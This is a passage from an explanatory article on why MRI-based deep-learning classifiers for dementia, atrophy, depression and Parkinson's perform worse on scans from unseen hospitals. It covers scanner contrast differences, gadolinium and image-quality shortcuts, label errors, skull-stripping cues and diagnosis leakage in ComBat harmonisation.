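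AVRA did much worse at the Philips centre than its average across the 12 sites, matching the radiologist's grade only about half the time. Its accuracy at the other 11 sites works out at about 66%, close to the 68% on ADNI, so most of the apparent decline across Europe came from one hospital.

### Why one external hospital is not enough

If AVRA had been tested only at the Siemens centre, it would have seemed to work nearly as well in a new hospital as on ADNI, but if it had been tested only at the Philips centre, it would have seemed unusable. Either would have been a proper unseen-site test on more than 100 patients. Mårtensson and colleagues call the variation between test sets "concerning" and argue that researchers need several external cohorts to judge how a network will perform in clinics.

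The difference is not obviously due to the patients. At the Philips centre, 16% of the radiologist's scores were 0 (11% in the ADNI training data), 40% were 1 (40%), 29% were 2 (29%), 11% were 3 (14%) and 4% were 4 (6%). Women made up 23% of the Philips centre's patients and 41% of ADNI's, but the scale does not depend on sex.

Grey and white matter, however, had visibly different intensities in the Philips centre's images from those in ADNI's. ADNI also had 3 T Philips scanners, but their settings were different. The inversion time, a delay that strongly affects the contrast between tissues, was 1,250 milliseconds at the Philips centre but mostly 1,000 on ADNI's 3 T Philips machines. At the Siemens centre it was 900 milliseconds, the same as on ADNI's 3 T Siemens machines. Other settings differed too, and the team did not vary them one at a time, so the study can't show which of them mattered.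 But a developer can't assume that a classifier will work on a scanner just because the training data included the same make and field strength.

At the Philips centre, the ADNI-only version of AVRA erred mostly by scoring scans too low. Its root mean squared error there was 0.87 of a grade, compared with 0.51 on ADNI. An error of that size could move a 70-year-old patient from a grade of 2, which is abnormal at that age, to 1, which is normal. A shift that was the same for every patient would not show up in the AUC.

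The same bias may explain why the ADNI-only version did worst on Alzheimer's disease, which dominated its training data. Across the 12 sites, its kappa was 0.51 for Alzheimer's patients, 0.63 for those with dementia with Lewy bodies and 0.69 for those with Parkinson's disease with dementia. The Alzheimer's patients had more severe atrophy, and the network's scores were furthest below the radiologist's at the higher grades. Scanner differences could also have contributed, since the team did not match the three groups for scanner. The results give no sign that unfamiliar diseases made AVRA less accurate.

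### Adding clinical scans to training

Mårtensson and colleagues kept every training set at 1,568 scans, because networks usually improve with more training data and a larger set would not have shown whether variety helps. For each scan they added from another cohort, they removed an ADNI scan with the same scores, which also kept the distribution of scores constant. The next table gives the preprint's results for ADNI and for hospitals that contributed no training scans. "Ten European sites" means all the sites in the consortium except the Philips and Siemens centres.

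| Scans replacing part of ADNI in training | Philips centre, kappa | Philips centre, accuracy | Siemens centre, kappa | ADNI, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| AddNeuroMed | 0.33 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Swedish clinic | 0.51 | 58% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Ten European sites | 0.38 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Swedish clinic and ten sites | 0.55 | 57% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.58 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.70 |

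Including AddNeuroMed scans in the training data did not improve agreement at the Philips centre, as expected, since that cohort resembles ADNI. The 318 training scans from the Swedish clinic raised kappa there from 0.34 to 0.51, even though all of them came from Siemens machines. Training on all three sources raised it to 0.58, which closed about two thirds of the gap with ADNI but was still just below the usual range for agreement between two radiologists. Agreement improved little or not at all at the Siemens centre, where AVRA already worked well. Replacing about half of the ADNI training scans did not reduce agreement on ADNI.

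Rounding partly explains why the scans from the ten European sites seem to have helped surprisingly little on their own. They cut the mean squared error at the Philips centre from 0.75 to 0.44, and the Swedish scans cut it to 0.40. Many predictions moved closer to the radiologist's score without crossing the halfway point to the correct grade. In the journal version, which averages the five networks' results, the kappas for the two sources are closer together, at 0.42 for the ten sites and 0.49 for the Swedish clinic. Kappa rises from 0.30 with ADNI alone to 0.52 with all three sources.

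In the preprint, adding European patients with dementia with Lewy bodies to AVRA's ADNI training data raised kappa for the European Alzheimer's patients from 0.51 to 0.65. The added patients had a different disease from the test patients but came from the same group of hospitals, so familiar scanners are the more likely reason for the gain. However, adding the European Alzheimer's patients to the training data left kappa for those with Lewy body dementia unchanged at 0.63.

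A hospital could also add some of its own scans to a classifier's training data before using it. To imitate this, the team added a quarter or a half of the scans from the 12 sites to AVRA's training data, then tested it on half of the scans from those sites. Kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.63 with a quarter and to 0.67 with a half. This was a mixed-site split, so these modest gains apply to hospitals that can supply scored scans of their own.

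All of these results come from one network design, with training settings that the team chose for their performance on data like the training set. More recent studies of other tasks also support varied training data. *Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI* (2026) describes a network that estimates the share of tissue protons bound to large molecules, which is related to myelin, the fatty coating of nerve fibres. A version trained without one Philips protocol averaged 0.126 for white matter on scans from that protocol, compared with about 0.18 on the two groups of scans from protocols used in training. *MosaicMRI* (2026) found that networks trained to reconstruct scans of joints from a single type of protocol often did badly on other types, while a network trained on all types had the best overall average.

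AVRA's developers also moved to more varied data. *Medial temporal atrophy in preclinical dementia* (2020) used a version trained on more than 3,000 scans from several cohorts. Other tools are still developed on less varied data. *YOLOv8‐based framework for medial temporal lobe atrophy grading* (Deng and Lü, 2025) describes an automatic grader developed with 1,524 cases from ADNI and one local memory clinic. The AVRA results suggest that such a tool needs testing at several other hospitals before anyone can say how well it generalizes.

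### Twelve people on three scanners

The hospital comparisons involved different people as well as different scanners, so Mårtensson and colleagues also ran AVRA on an existing set of scans of the same people on different scanners. Three healthy volunteers and nine people with multiple sclerosis had each been scanned six times in one day, twice on each of three Siemens machines (two 1.5 T and one 3 T). They got off the table and were repositioned between scans.

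AVRA gave nearly identical scores to the two scans from the same machine, and to scans from the two 1.5 T machines. For some people, the 3 T scans scored differently from the others, but not always in the same direction. Adding a fixed amount to every 3 T score would therefore not have removed the differences. The team expects AVRA to be useful for following patients over time if they return to the same scanner.

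The ADNI-only version scored these scans lower than the version trained on all the cohorts, as it had at the Philips centre. It was also more consistent from scanner to scanner for many of the participants, although it had agreed less well with the radiologist in the hospital tests. A network that always scores too low can still be very consistent. No radiologist had scored the 72 scans, so they can't be used to tell which version was more accurate. The participants were much younger than memory clinic patients, with an average age of 38, and the results may not hold for people with severe atrophy.

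### Contrast or quality

The study gives good evidence that unfamiliar tissue contrast can make a network fail, and much less evidence about the effect of poor image quality. The European scans were of "varying quality", but the team did not grade them or report agreement separately for good and poor scans. Some of the errors at the 12 sites may have come from movement, noise or low resolution, and there is no way to tell how many.

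At the Philips centre, contrast is the more plausible cause. Movement affects only some patients, whereas AVRA scored scans too low across the centre. Movement also tends to make the brain look smaller, which should raise atrophy scores. Neither argument is conclusive, since a faulty coil or a noisy protocol could affect every patient at a site. With quality grades for each scan, the team could have checked whether AVRA also failed on the centre's clearest images.

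Data preparation may already have removed some poor scans. Mårtensson and colleagues list insufficient scan quality among the reasons for excluding patients from the Swedish clinic's data, although their later paper on the same cohort mentions only a history of brain injury. While developing AVRA, they also dropped 144 of 5,355 images because the software failed to align the head automatically, though they note that a radiologist could have scored most of these. The loss was under 3%, so it can't have changed the measured accuracy much, but it shows that a scan can be good enough for a radiologist and still fail in the software.

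The journal version suggests that more preprocessing might reduce the differences between scanners. AVRA's brightness adjustment gives every image the same average and spread but leaves the relative brightness of grey and white matter largely unchanged, so standardising the tissues separately might help. However, the team points out that programs such as FreeSurfer process images extensively and still give different results on different scanners.

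### An Alzheimer's classifier trained on one protocol

Song, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer’s disease*, took a different approach. They trained a classifier on scans of 1,192 Alzheimer's patients and 2,765 people with normal cognition from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, all made with the same 3 T Philips protocol. Instead of adding variety to the training data, they changed the network and its training in four steps:

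- The network processed each of three slices through the hippocampus separately before combining them.
- It standardised the contrast of each image's internal features, using only that image.
- During training, it also saw blends of two scans with correspondingly blended labels.
- The training procedure favoured solutions in which small changes to the network's weights made little difference to its errors.

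With all four changes, the classifier had an AUC of 0.987 on Samsung patients held back from training and 0.940 on 739 people from ADNI, whose scans came from three manufacturers. With none of them, the AUC on ADNI was 0.827. The changes helped much less on patients from Samsung, the hospital that supplied the training scans, so a developer who tested only on those patients would have had little reason to adopt them. For example, processing the slices separately raised the AUC by 0.009 on Samsung scans and by 0.059 on ADNI.

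A classifier trained on a single protocol can thus do well elsewhere, at least at separating people with dementia from people with normal cognition. That is easier than choosing between neighbouring grades of atrophy, because a moderate shift in the score leaves many people on the correct side of the threshold. The drop from 0.987 to 0.940 could come from the scanners or from the patients, since ADNI differs from Samsung in both and the label here is a diagnosis. Accuracy on ADNI was 88% at the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Song and colleagues do not make clear whether they chose that threshold on the ADNI data. If they did, a hospital using a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

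Ten people had scans both at Samsung, on a 3 T Philips machine, and at a second centre, on a 1.5 T GE machine. The design changes brought the classifier's two scores for each person closer together. The scans were 300 days apart on average, so some of the remaining difference could reflect real brain changes.

Finally, Song and colleagues tested the classifier on low-resolution images. Hospitals often make scans with slices about 5 mm thick because they are quicker and cheaper, but most public datasets contain only detailed 3D scans. The team therefore simulated low-resolution scans by keeping at most 25 evenly spaced slices from each 3D scan. Without retraining, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.987 to 0.940 on Samsung patients and from 0.940 to 0.875 on ADNI. Unlike the AVRA study, this experiment changed one aspect of image quality while keeping the people and the original scans almost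 the same. However, it was an easier test than real low-resolution scans would be, because the simulated slices were as sharp as the originals, while real thick slices blur the tissue across their depth. Real low-resolution scans may also have different contrast.

Before classification, software had to fit each brain to a standard template. This failed for some of the simulated low-resolution images, which the team excluded. ADNI lost only one person, but the Premier cohort, which had used the same protocol as Samsung, went from 165 patients and 69 controls to 126 patients and 2 controls. An AUC based on two controls means very little, and Song and colleagues set the Premier result aside when they described the overall trend. The exclusions were also strongly related to diagnosis. Labelling every failed image healthy and every successful one Alzheimer's would have given a balanced accuracy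 of 87% in that cohort.

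## Dementia detection in Paris hospitals

In *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, Bottani and colleagues (2023) trained and tested dementia classifiers on routine T1-weighted scans from 39 hospitals in Greater Paris and compared the results with those on ADNI. Song and colleagues, by contrast, imitated hospital images by thinning out research scans.

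The classifiers did considerably worse on the hospital scans. They had also learned to use image quality and gadolinium, the injected contrast agent, as cues to the diagnosis. These shortcuts, which are unrelated to dementia itself, raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. Once the team removed them, performance was "very poor". The study's abstract doesn't give balanced accuracy for the separate conditions, so the 17 points measure only how much the shortcuts helped.

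### Finding patients through diagnostic codes

The Paris team searched hospital records for diagnosis codes from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). For example, F00 stands for dementia in Alzheimer's disease, F01 for vascular dementia and F03 for unspecified dementia. In a research cohort, by contrast, doctors examine each volunteer to make a diagnosis. Codes let researchers find patients in a very large archive without reading their notes, but some of the resulting labels are wrong.

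When a patient with dementia is admitted for a broken hip, staff may not record the dementia, and the patient can then end up among the controls. A doctor may also enter a dementia code on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Because the archive covers several decades, a patient who received the code in 2018 may have had a healthy brain when scanned in 2008.

English data give an idea of how common such errors can be. According to *Association of neuroticism with incident dementia, neuroimaging outcomes, and cognitive function*, hospital inpatient records identify dementia with 78% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 200 of them with dementia, codes this accurate would identify 156 cases, miss 44, and wrongly label 64 of the 800 patients without dementia. That means 156 of the 220 patients labelled with dementia (71%) would have it, and 736 of the 780 labelled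 as controls (94%) would be free of it.

Wrong labels in the test set make a classifier look worse than it is. If its mistakes are unrelated to the coding mistakes, the effect is:

measured balanced accuracy − 50% = (a + b − 1) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

Here a is the share of labelled patients who really have dementia, and b is the share of labelled controls who don't. In the example, a + b − 1 is 0.65, so a classifier with a true balanced accuracy of 90% would appear to have 76%. Label errors in the training data could lower the figure further by making the disease harder to learn.

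A Scottish study of routine scans, *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data* (2026), used a more careful labelling method. An algorithm that the researchers had already validated searched the medical records for dementia and put cases it could not classify into a separate group. Controls had to have either remained free of dementia for at least six years after the scan or died without it. This makes it much less likely that a control was already ill when scanned, but it also left a smaller dataset of 259 people who later developed dementia and 259 controls matched by age and sex.

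### How gadolinium became a cue

The Paris team's later paper, *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* (2024), explains that T1-weighted scans with gadolinium are used to study lesions such as tumours, and scans without it to study neurodegenerative diseases. The Paris archive holds scans of adults with any condition that calls for a brain MRI, including stroke, multiple sclerosis and tumours. Gadolinium was therefore probably more common among the controls than among the people with dementia.

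A neural network can easily detect gadolinium in a scan. Software that the team built to sort the archive could do so about as well as trained raters. Gadolinium could also raise the accuracy of a classifier that receives only volumes, because it makes FreeSurfer report more grey matter. If mostly controls received it, the difference in grey matter between them and the dementia patients would look larger than it is.

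The following invented numbers show how far this cue alone can take a classifier:

| | Dementia patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium | 100 | 300 |
| No gadolinium | 400 | 200 |

A program that labels everyone scanned without gadolinium as having dementia would correctly label 400 of the 500 patients and 300 of the 500 controls, giving a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 60% and a balanced accuracy of 70%. In general, the balanced accuracy of such a rule is 50% plus half the difference between the two groups' rates of gadolinium use, which here are 60% for controls and 20% for patients.

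By the same arithmetic, a 17-point bias would require gadolinium use to differ between patients and controls by roughly 34 percentage points or more, if gadolinium were the only shortcut and its use were unrelated to anatomy within each group. The difference could have been smaller in Paris, because image quality was a second cue.

Such a classifier could be useless in memory clinics, which are the most likely to want one. A clinic might scan all its patients without gadolinium, whether or not they have dementia, and the program in the example would then label every one of them as having dementia. A real network that also used some anatomy would make this mistake less often, but would still produce too many false positives.

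### Image quality as a second cue

In the archive, scans with gadolinium were more often of poor quality. Bottani and colleagues had 5,500 images graded manually, and the percentages they published in 2021 imply that about 60% of the proper T1-weighted scans involved gadolinium. Raters graded about 52% of the scans with gadolinium as bad, compared with 24% of those without it.

Raters gave 90% of the bad scans the worst grade for tissue contrast, which meant that the two tissues were hard to tell apart everywhere in the brain. Of the scans with the worst grade for movement, 73% also had the worst grade for contrast. A classifier that picked up on scan quality in these hospitals may therefore have relied more on faint tissue boundaries than on the ghosting and ringing that movement causes.

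It is harder to guess which group had the worse scans than which group had more gadolinium. The link between gadolinium and bad grades suggests that controls had worse scans, but people with dementia may find it harder to lie still, which would make theirs worse. A network can use a difference in either direction as a shortcut. An earlier example showed that poor quality alone can give a balanced accuracy of 65%.

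Bottani and colleagues (2023) call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unconscious movements by its questioners. The horse answered correctly as long as the questioner knew the answer. Similarly, a classifier can do well as long as the test scans contain the same cue as the training scans.

### Rebalancing the training data

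To find out how much a cue contributes, researchers can train a classifier on data in which the cue is unrelated to the diagnosis. In the example, they could keep all 100 dementia patients with gadolinium but only 100 of the 300 controls with it, and all 200 controls without gadolinium but only 200 of the 400 patients without it. Each group would then have 300 people, a third of them with gadolinium. The simple rule would detect 67% of patients and clear 33% of controls, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

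Researchers need to match the diagnostic groups on every combination of gadolinium use and scan quality, because balancing each separately would not be enough. With gadolinium present or absent and three quality grades, there are six combinations. Suppose a third of each group had gadolinium and a third had bad scans, but all the bad scans in one group had gadolinium and none in the other did. A classifier could then infer the diagnosis from the two features together, though not from either alone.

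The upward bias in Paris depended on the test data as well as the training data. Relying on gadolinium improves a network's test score only if gadolinium use differs between diagnostic groups in the test set in a similar way to the training set. An ordinary random split preserves that imbalance, so it cannot expose the shortcut, just as a split that mixes sites cannot expose a site effect.

In the example, rebalancing removes 400 of the 1,000 scans. A network trained on less data usually does worse, and this drop in performance can be mistaken for the loss of a shortcut. Training another network on 600 scans chosen at random, with the imbalance left in, separates the two effects. Only the difference in performance between the two 600-scan networks measures the shortcut's effect.

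Matching for gadolinium and quality also leaves other cues in the images. Of the 5,500 images graded in 2021, 3,752 came from Siemens scanners and 1,710 from GE scanners, and 59% came from 3 T machines. If one hospital had a large memory clinic, its scanner could indicate dementia. Age could also be a cue because older brains are smaller on average, which is why the Scottish team matched its groups for age. But performance in Paris was very poor after rebalancing, so no remaining cue can have helped much.

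### Converting scans instead of discarding them

In a 2024 paper, the Paris team tried to keep the scans with gadolinium by converting them into images that look like scans without it. They took 307 pairs of scans, each made with and without gadolinium in the same session, and trained neural networks to do the conversion on 230 of the pairs. They tested the networks on the other 77 pairs. In 51 of those, the scan with gadolinium was low quality.

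The converted images resembled the real gadolinium-free scans more closely than the originals did. They also gave grey matter, white matter and fluid volumes closer to those from the real gadolinium-free scans. Converting images could therefore help a classifier that works from volumes, and it would let developers balance their data while excluding fewer patients.

A network could still use a shortcut even if the converted scans give accurate volumes. If most of those scans belong to controls, it might learn to recognise traces of the conversion instead. Developers could check by training a classifier to tell converted scans from real ones. The team also excluded 52 pairs in which very large lesions had altered the surrounding brain, so the conversion remains untested on some of the patients most likely to need gadolinium.

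### Whether dropping bad scans would have helped

The 2021 grading shows that excluding bad scans would do little about the gadolinium shortcut, even though bad scans were more likely to involve gadolinium. The table covers only proper T1-weighted scans of the whole brain, and its figures are calculated from the percentages that Bottani and colleagues published.

| Scans kept | Share of scans kept | Share of kept scans with gadolinium |
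|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 60% |
| Good and medium | 59% | 49% |
| Good only | 22% | 41% |

A scan with gadolinium can get the top grade for movement, contrast and noise, because gadolinium is not a fault in the image. Removing every bad scan would still leave gadolinium in about half of the rest. Keeping only good scans would discard nearly four fifths of the data and still leave gadolinium in two of every five remaining scans. If the scans with gadolinium belonged mostly to controls, the classifier could still use it as a cue.

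Excluding poor-quality scans could even strengthen the shortcut. Its strength depends on how much gadolinium use differs between patients and controls among the remaining scans, which the overall rates in the table do not show. If the poor-quality scans with gadolinium came from both groups but the good ones came almost entirely from controls, gadolinium would predict the diagnosis better after exclusion than before. To check this, a developer has to count scans by diagnosis, gadolinium use and quality grade together.

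The Scottish researchers instead checked the images by hand and removed those with artefacts, such as incomplete brains, and those with anatomical lesions. Excluding scans with lesions removes many of the people who would have needed gadolinium, so it probably weakens that shortcut, but it also removes patients whom a hospital would still have to diagnose.

### Why the hospital results fell short of ADNI

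The shortcuts inflated the Paris results, so they cannot explain why the classifiers did worse there than on ADNI. The gap in how well the classifiers recognised dementia itself must therefore be wider than the uncorrected results show.

The comparison clearly rules out only that explanation. The hospital data also differed from ADNI in labels, controls, image quality and possibly the number of training scans, so a single comparison between the two datasets cannot separate the effects of these differences.

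Label errors probably explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. If the Paris codes were wrong as often as the English ones, a true balanced accuracy of 90% would be measured as 76%. For it to be measured as 60%, the codes would have to be wrong for more than a third of the people in each group. These estimates are rough, because the Paris codes may be less accurate than the English ones and bad labels also interfere with training.

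Careful diagnosis does not guarantee good results on routine scans either. Morin and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, studied 239 patients at one memory clinic. Three neurologists had agreed on each diagnosis, using symptoms, spinal fluid tests and imaging. Hippocampal volume, measured by commercial or free software, still gave balanced accuracies of only 46% to 71%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the patients had cognitive problems, which made them harder to tell apart than people with and without dementia, and because a single volume contains much less information than a whole scan.

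Sicker controls are a strong candidate explanation for the weaker dementia detection in Paris. ADNI excluded people with other illnesses that alter the brain, as *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic* (2015) notes, whereas everyone in the Paris archive had a medical reason to be scanned. Multiple sclerosis can shrink the brain, and a tumour or a stroke can distort it. A network that has learned to associate lost tissue with dementia would wrongly classify some of these people as having it, and a network trained on them would have to learn a harder distinction. Better labels or clearer images would not solve either problem.

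The drop was smaller in the 2015 study itself. The classifier's AUC for predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would get worse fell from 0.80 in the training set to 0.73 in a clinic. But only 28 clinic patients had the necessary follow-up, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians reached an AUC of 0.81, which suggests that these patients were hard for anyone to classify.

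Having too few training scans may explain more of the gap between ADNI and hospital results than the size of hospital archives suggests. The Paris team's 2024 paper began with 9,941 images, of which 7,397 were proper T1-weighted scans of the brain. Only some of those would have come from people with a dementia code, and matching on gadolinium and quality would shrink the set further. Training a network on an equally small random sample of ADNI would show how much of the gap is due to the number of scans.

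Poor images may still lower accuracy after rebalancing. Matching the groups for quality makes bad scans equally common among patients and controls, so the network can no longer use image quality as a cue to diagnosis, but it does not make any scan clearer. If a blurred scan hides the hippocampus, the network still loses information about the disease. The fall in accuracy after rebalancing therefore reflects the loss of the cue, not the effect of poor image quality on diagnosis.

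Researchers could partly separate these causes using ADNI alone. They could mislabel a known proportion of people, cut the training set to the size of the hospital's, and add blur and noise to the images of both patients and controls, making these changes first one at a time and then together. If accuracy stayed well above the hospital's, the difference in controls would be the most likely reason for the remaining gap.

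### A shortcut in clean research scans

Nearly all of ADNI's scans pass quality control, and its protocol does not call for gadolinium. A classifier trained on these scans can still use cues its developers did not intend. Tinauer and colleagues (2025) found one such cue that comes from skull-stripping, a common preprocessing step in which software deletes the skull, eyes and other tissue outside the brain. Developers often use skull-stripping to stop a network from learning from those parts of the head.

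The team used 990 ADNI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from controls. Networks trained on images of the whole head were 71.1% accurate, and networks trained on skull-stripped images were 81.6% accurate. The team then turned every voxel in the skull-stripped images either black or white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy was still between 78% and 82%, depending on the brightness threshold used to separate black from white.

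The networks evidently did not need the contrast between grey and white matter. A black-and-white image still shows the brain's outline and, at some cut-offs, the fluid-filled spaces inside it. Tinauer and colleagues also made heatmaps of the voxels that contributed most to a network's output. The heatmaps highlighted brain shrinkage and features produced by the skull-stripping.

How much of this counts as a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so an outline with wider grooves is a real sign of it. But the outline in a stripped image also depends on where the software cuts. A shrunken brain has more fluid around it, and the software may leave more of that fluid in the image or trim the edge differently. These differences would predict the diagnosis in ADNI without being part of the patient's anatomy, and they could change with different software or a new version of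 the same software.

The rise from 71.1% to 81.6% does not show whether the network relies on the edge left by skull-stripping, because skull-stripping also makes the task simpler. The network no longer has to learn to ignore the jaw and neck, which could help a great deal with fewer than 2,000 training scans. A more direct test would be to strip the same test scans with a second program. If accuracy fell, the network must have relied partly on the way the first program draws the edge. Moving the edge in or out by a random amount during training would make it harder for the network to learn such a cue.

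Poor contrast between grey and white matter was the main fault in the Paris scans graded bad, yet networks could classify ADNI scans about as well from the black-and-white images, which lack that contrast. Weak contrast alone therefore need not ruin a classifier, provided that the software can still find the edge of the brain. The software may misplace that edge on a blurred hospital scan, or on one in which gadolinium has brightened the membranes around the brain. A network that depends on the outline would then make errors that would not show up in a test on ADNI.

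## Depression and Parkinson's classifiers that can learn the site

Researchers who need thousands of scans usually pool them from many hospitals. If patients and controls are unevenly spread across hospitals, a classifier can use the site to guess the diagnosis. Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*. They used scans of 2,288 people with major depression and 3,077 controls from 30 cohorts in ENIGMA, a worldwide consortium that pools brain-imaging data.

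### A depression benchmark

FreeSurfer reduced each scan to 152 measurements: the thickness and surface area of 68 regions of the cortex, and the volumes of 16 deeper brain structures. The team trained eight fairly simple classifiers on these numbers, including support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two groups. They divided the people into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

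In the mixed-site split, every cohort had members in all ten parts, while in the unseen-site test, each cohort stayed within one part. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the eight classifiers, with and without ComBat, a widely used harmonisation method.

| | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-site split | 60.9–63.9% | 50.7–52.9% |
| Unseen sites | 50.2–52.7% | 50.6–52.0% |

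ComBat removed nearly all of the classifiers' apparent ability to recognise depression, although Belov and colleagues had expected it to make them more accurate. On sites not used in training, the classifiers had almost no such ability even without ComBat.

Quality control had not prevented the problem. Under the ENIGMA protocol, researchers inspect every FreeSurfer outline by eye and check the measurements for outliers. Belov and colleagues also excluded 207 of 5,572 people who were missing more than a quarter of their measurements. These checks find faulty outlines and incomplete data, but they don't detect site effects.

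Site effects can also produce false clinical findings. In the mixed-site split without ComBat, the best balanced accuracy was 71.6% when the patients were taking antidepressants and 56.4% when they were not. On unseen sites, the figures were 56.0% and 56.4%. Without the unseen-site results, the gap could be mistaken for evidence that depression is more visible in the brains of people on medication. Patients on antidepressants were probably concentrated in certain cohorts, which would make their diagnosis easier to predict from the cohort. A gap between men (63.2%) and women (58.5%) also disappeared on unseen sites.

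### Guessing the diagnosis from the cohort

The cohorts differed greatly in their mix of patients and controls. Four of them contained only patients.

| Cohort | Patients | Controls | More common diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP-T0 | 310 | 919 | Healthy |
| SHIP-S2 | 136 | 443 | Healthy |
| MPIP | 337 | 211 | Depression |
| NESDA | 154 | 65 | Depression |
| Four patient-only cohorts | 178 | 0 | Depression |
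| Other 22 cohorts | 1,173 | 1,439 | Varies |

A program could guess each person's diagnosis without any brain data by choosing the more common diagnosis in that person's cohort. Belov and colleagues do not report how well this would work, but it can be calculated from the cohort sizes they list. The program would label everyone in 16 cohorts depressed and everyone in the other 14 healthy. It would correctly identify 1,268 of the 2,288 patients (55% sensitivity) and 2,378 of the 3,077 controls (77% specificity), giving a balanced accuracy of about 66%.

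A rule that labels everyone in a cohort as depressed whenever the cohort's share of patients exceeds the 43% in the whole dataset reaches 67%. The best classifier using 152 brain measurements reached 63.9%. In a mixed-site split, a classifier can learn each cohort's share of patients during training.

The calculation shows that the cohort could account for the entire mixed-site result, but it doesn't show that the classifiers used the cohort. Belov and colleagues tested that more directly. They dropped the cohorts without controls, then equalised the numbers of patients and controls within each remaining cohort. In a mixed-site split of these data, balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

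Having less data could explain some of that fall, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. If the team equalised the groups by discarding people, at most 3,438 of the 5,365 remained. But classifiers trained and tested within one of the larger cohorts, where everyone shares a site, also reached only 50 to 55%.

The team also trained a classifier to identify the cohort, and it performed much better than the depression classifiers. Removing the effects of age and sex from the measurements made little difference. The classifier was most accurate at identifying the type of scanner, so it probably relied mainly on differences in equipment and protocol.

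Excluding poor scans can make the site predictive of diagnosis when it wasn't before. Suppose two hospitals each scan 50 patients and 50 controls, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis. At the first hospital, 40% of patients and 10% of controls have poor scans. After exclusion it has 30 patients and 45 controls, while the second hospital, where every scan was good, still has 50 of each. Labelling everyone at the first hospital healthy and everyone at the second a patient now gives a balanced accuracy of 55%, up from 50%. Developers who exclude scans therefore need to recount the patients and controls at each site.

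### How ComBat adjusts a measurement

Geneticists first used ComBat to remove differences between batches of laboratory samples. It treats each brain measurement as a sum:

measurement = average + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × noise

In symbols, this is y = α + Xβ + γ + δε. The covariates, X, are characteristics such as age and sex whose effects the researchers want to keep. The shift, γ, moves all of a site's values up or down, and the scale, δ, spreads them out or squeezes them together. Each brain region has its own shift and scale at each site. ComBat estimates them and then reverses them:

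adjusted value = (measurement − average − covariate effects − site shift) ÷ site scale + average + covariate effects

For example, suppose people of a certain age and sex have an average cortical thickness of 2.50 mm in some region. One scanner adds 0.10 mm and multiplies each person's difference from the average by 1.25. If it measures 2.70 mm in one of these people, the adjusted value is (2.70 − 2.50 − 0.10) ÷ 1.25 + 2.50 = 2.58 mm.

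A small site gives unreliable estimates, because a few unusual people can move its average. ComBat therefore pulls each estimated shift towards the average of that site's shifts across all measurements. This is called shrinkage. With the measurements in standardised units, the formula is:

shift used = (n × τ² × raw shift + σ² × average shift) ÷ (n × τ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of scans from the site, τ² is the variance of the site's true shifts across measurements, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the raw shift for one region is 0.40, the site's average shift is 0.10, τ² is 0.05 and σ² is 1. With 20 scans, ComBat uses a shift of 0.25, halfway between the raw and average shifts. With 200 scans it uses 0.37, because the larger sample makes the raw shift more reliable. ComBat shrinks the scales in a similar way.

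### How harmonisation can leak the answer

If researchers fit ComBat to the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets, the test scans influence the adjustment. The reported accuracy is then for a classifier developed using information from the test scans, though not their diagnoses. Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, point to an earlier Parkinson's study that applied ComBat in this order and reported a rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.77. Belov and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating ComBat's values from the training data and applying them to the test data.

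A worse leak occurs when researchers include the diagnosis among the covariates. They may do this so that ComBat preserves the effect of the disease, but the adjustment formula then requires the diagnosis of every person whose scan it adjusts, including people in the test set.

The earlier example shows how the diagnosis gets into the data. Suppose the disease thins the region by 0.10 mm, so the expected thickness is 2.50 mm for a control and 2.40 mm for a patient. The same measurement of 2.70 mm becomes 2.58 mm if the person is labeled a control, but (2.70 − 2.40 − 0.10) ÷ 1.25 + 2.40 = 2.56 mm if the person is labeled a patient. The label alone causes this 0.02 mm difference, which would be hard to detect in one region, but a classifier can combine small differences from a hundred or more measurements.

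Saqib and Horovitz measured the effect of including the diagnosis as a covariate in ComBat, using scans of 216 people with Parkinson's disease and 156 healthy volunteers from 11 machines. With the covariate, the best classifier had a test AUC of 0.902, even though they had fitted ComBat only to the training data. Without it, the classifier that performed best in validation had a test AUC of 0.550. The test set contained only 71 people, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

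Results from individual scanners make the leak easier to see. On one scanner, a classifier trained only on that scanner's scans had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on scans from all the scanners, using the leaking version of ComBat, separated the same scanner's patients and controls perfectly in validation.

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) likewise found that the gains from ComBat came from leaked diagnoses when patients and controls were unevenly spread across sites. It proposes PrettYharmonize, a method that harmonises the data under different assumed diagnoses and uses the subtle differences between the results, so it never needs a test patient's true diagnosis. PrettYharmonize performed about as well as the methods that leak diagnoses, but only a test on an unseen site could show whether this performance carries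 over to a new hospital.

### A hospital that ComBat has not seen

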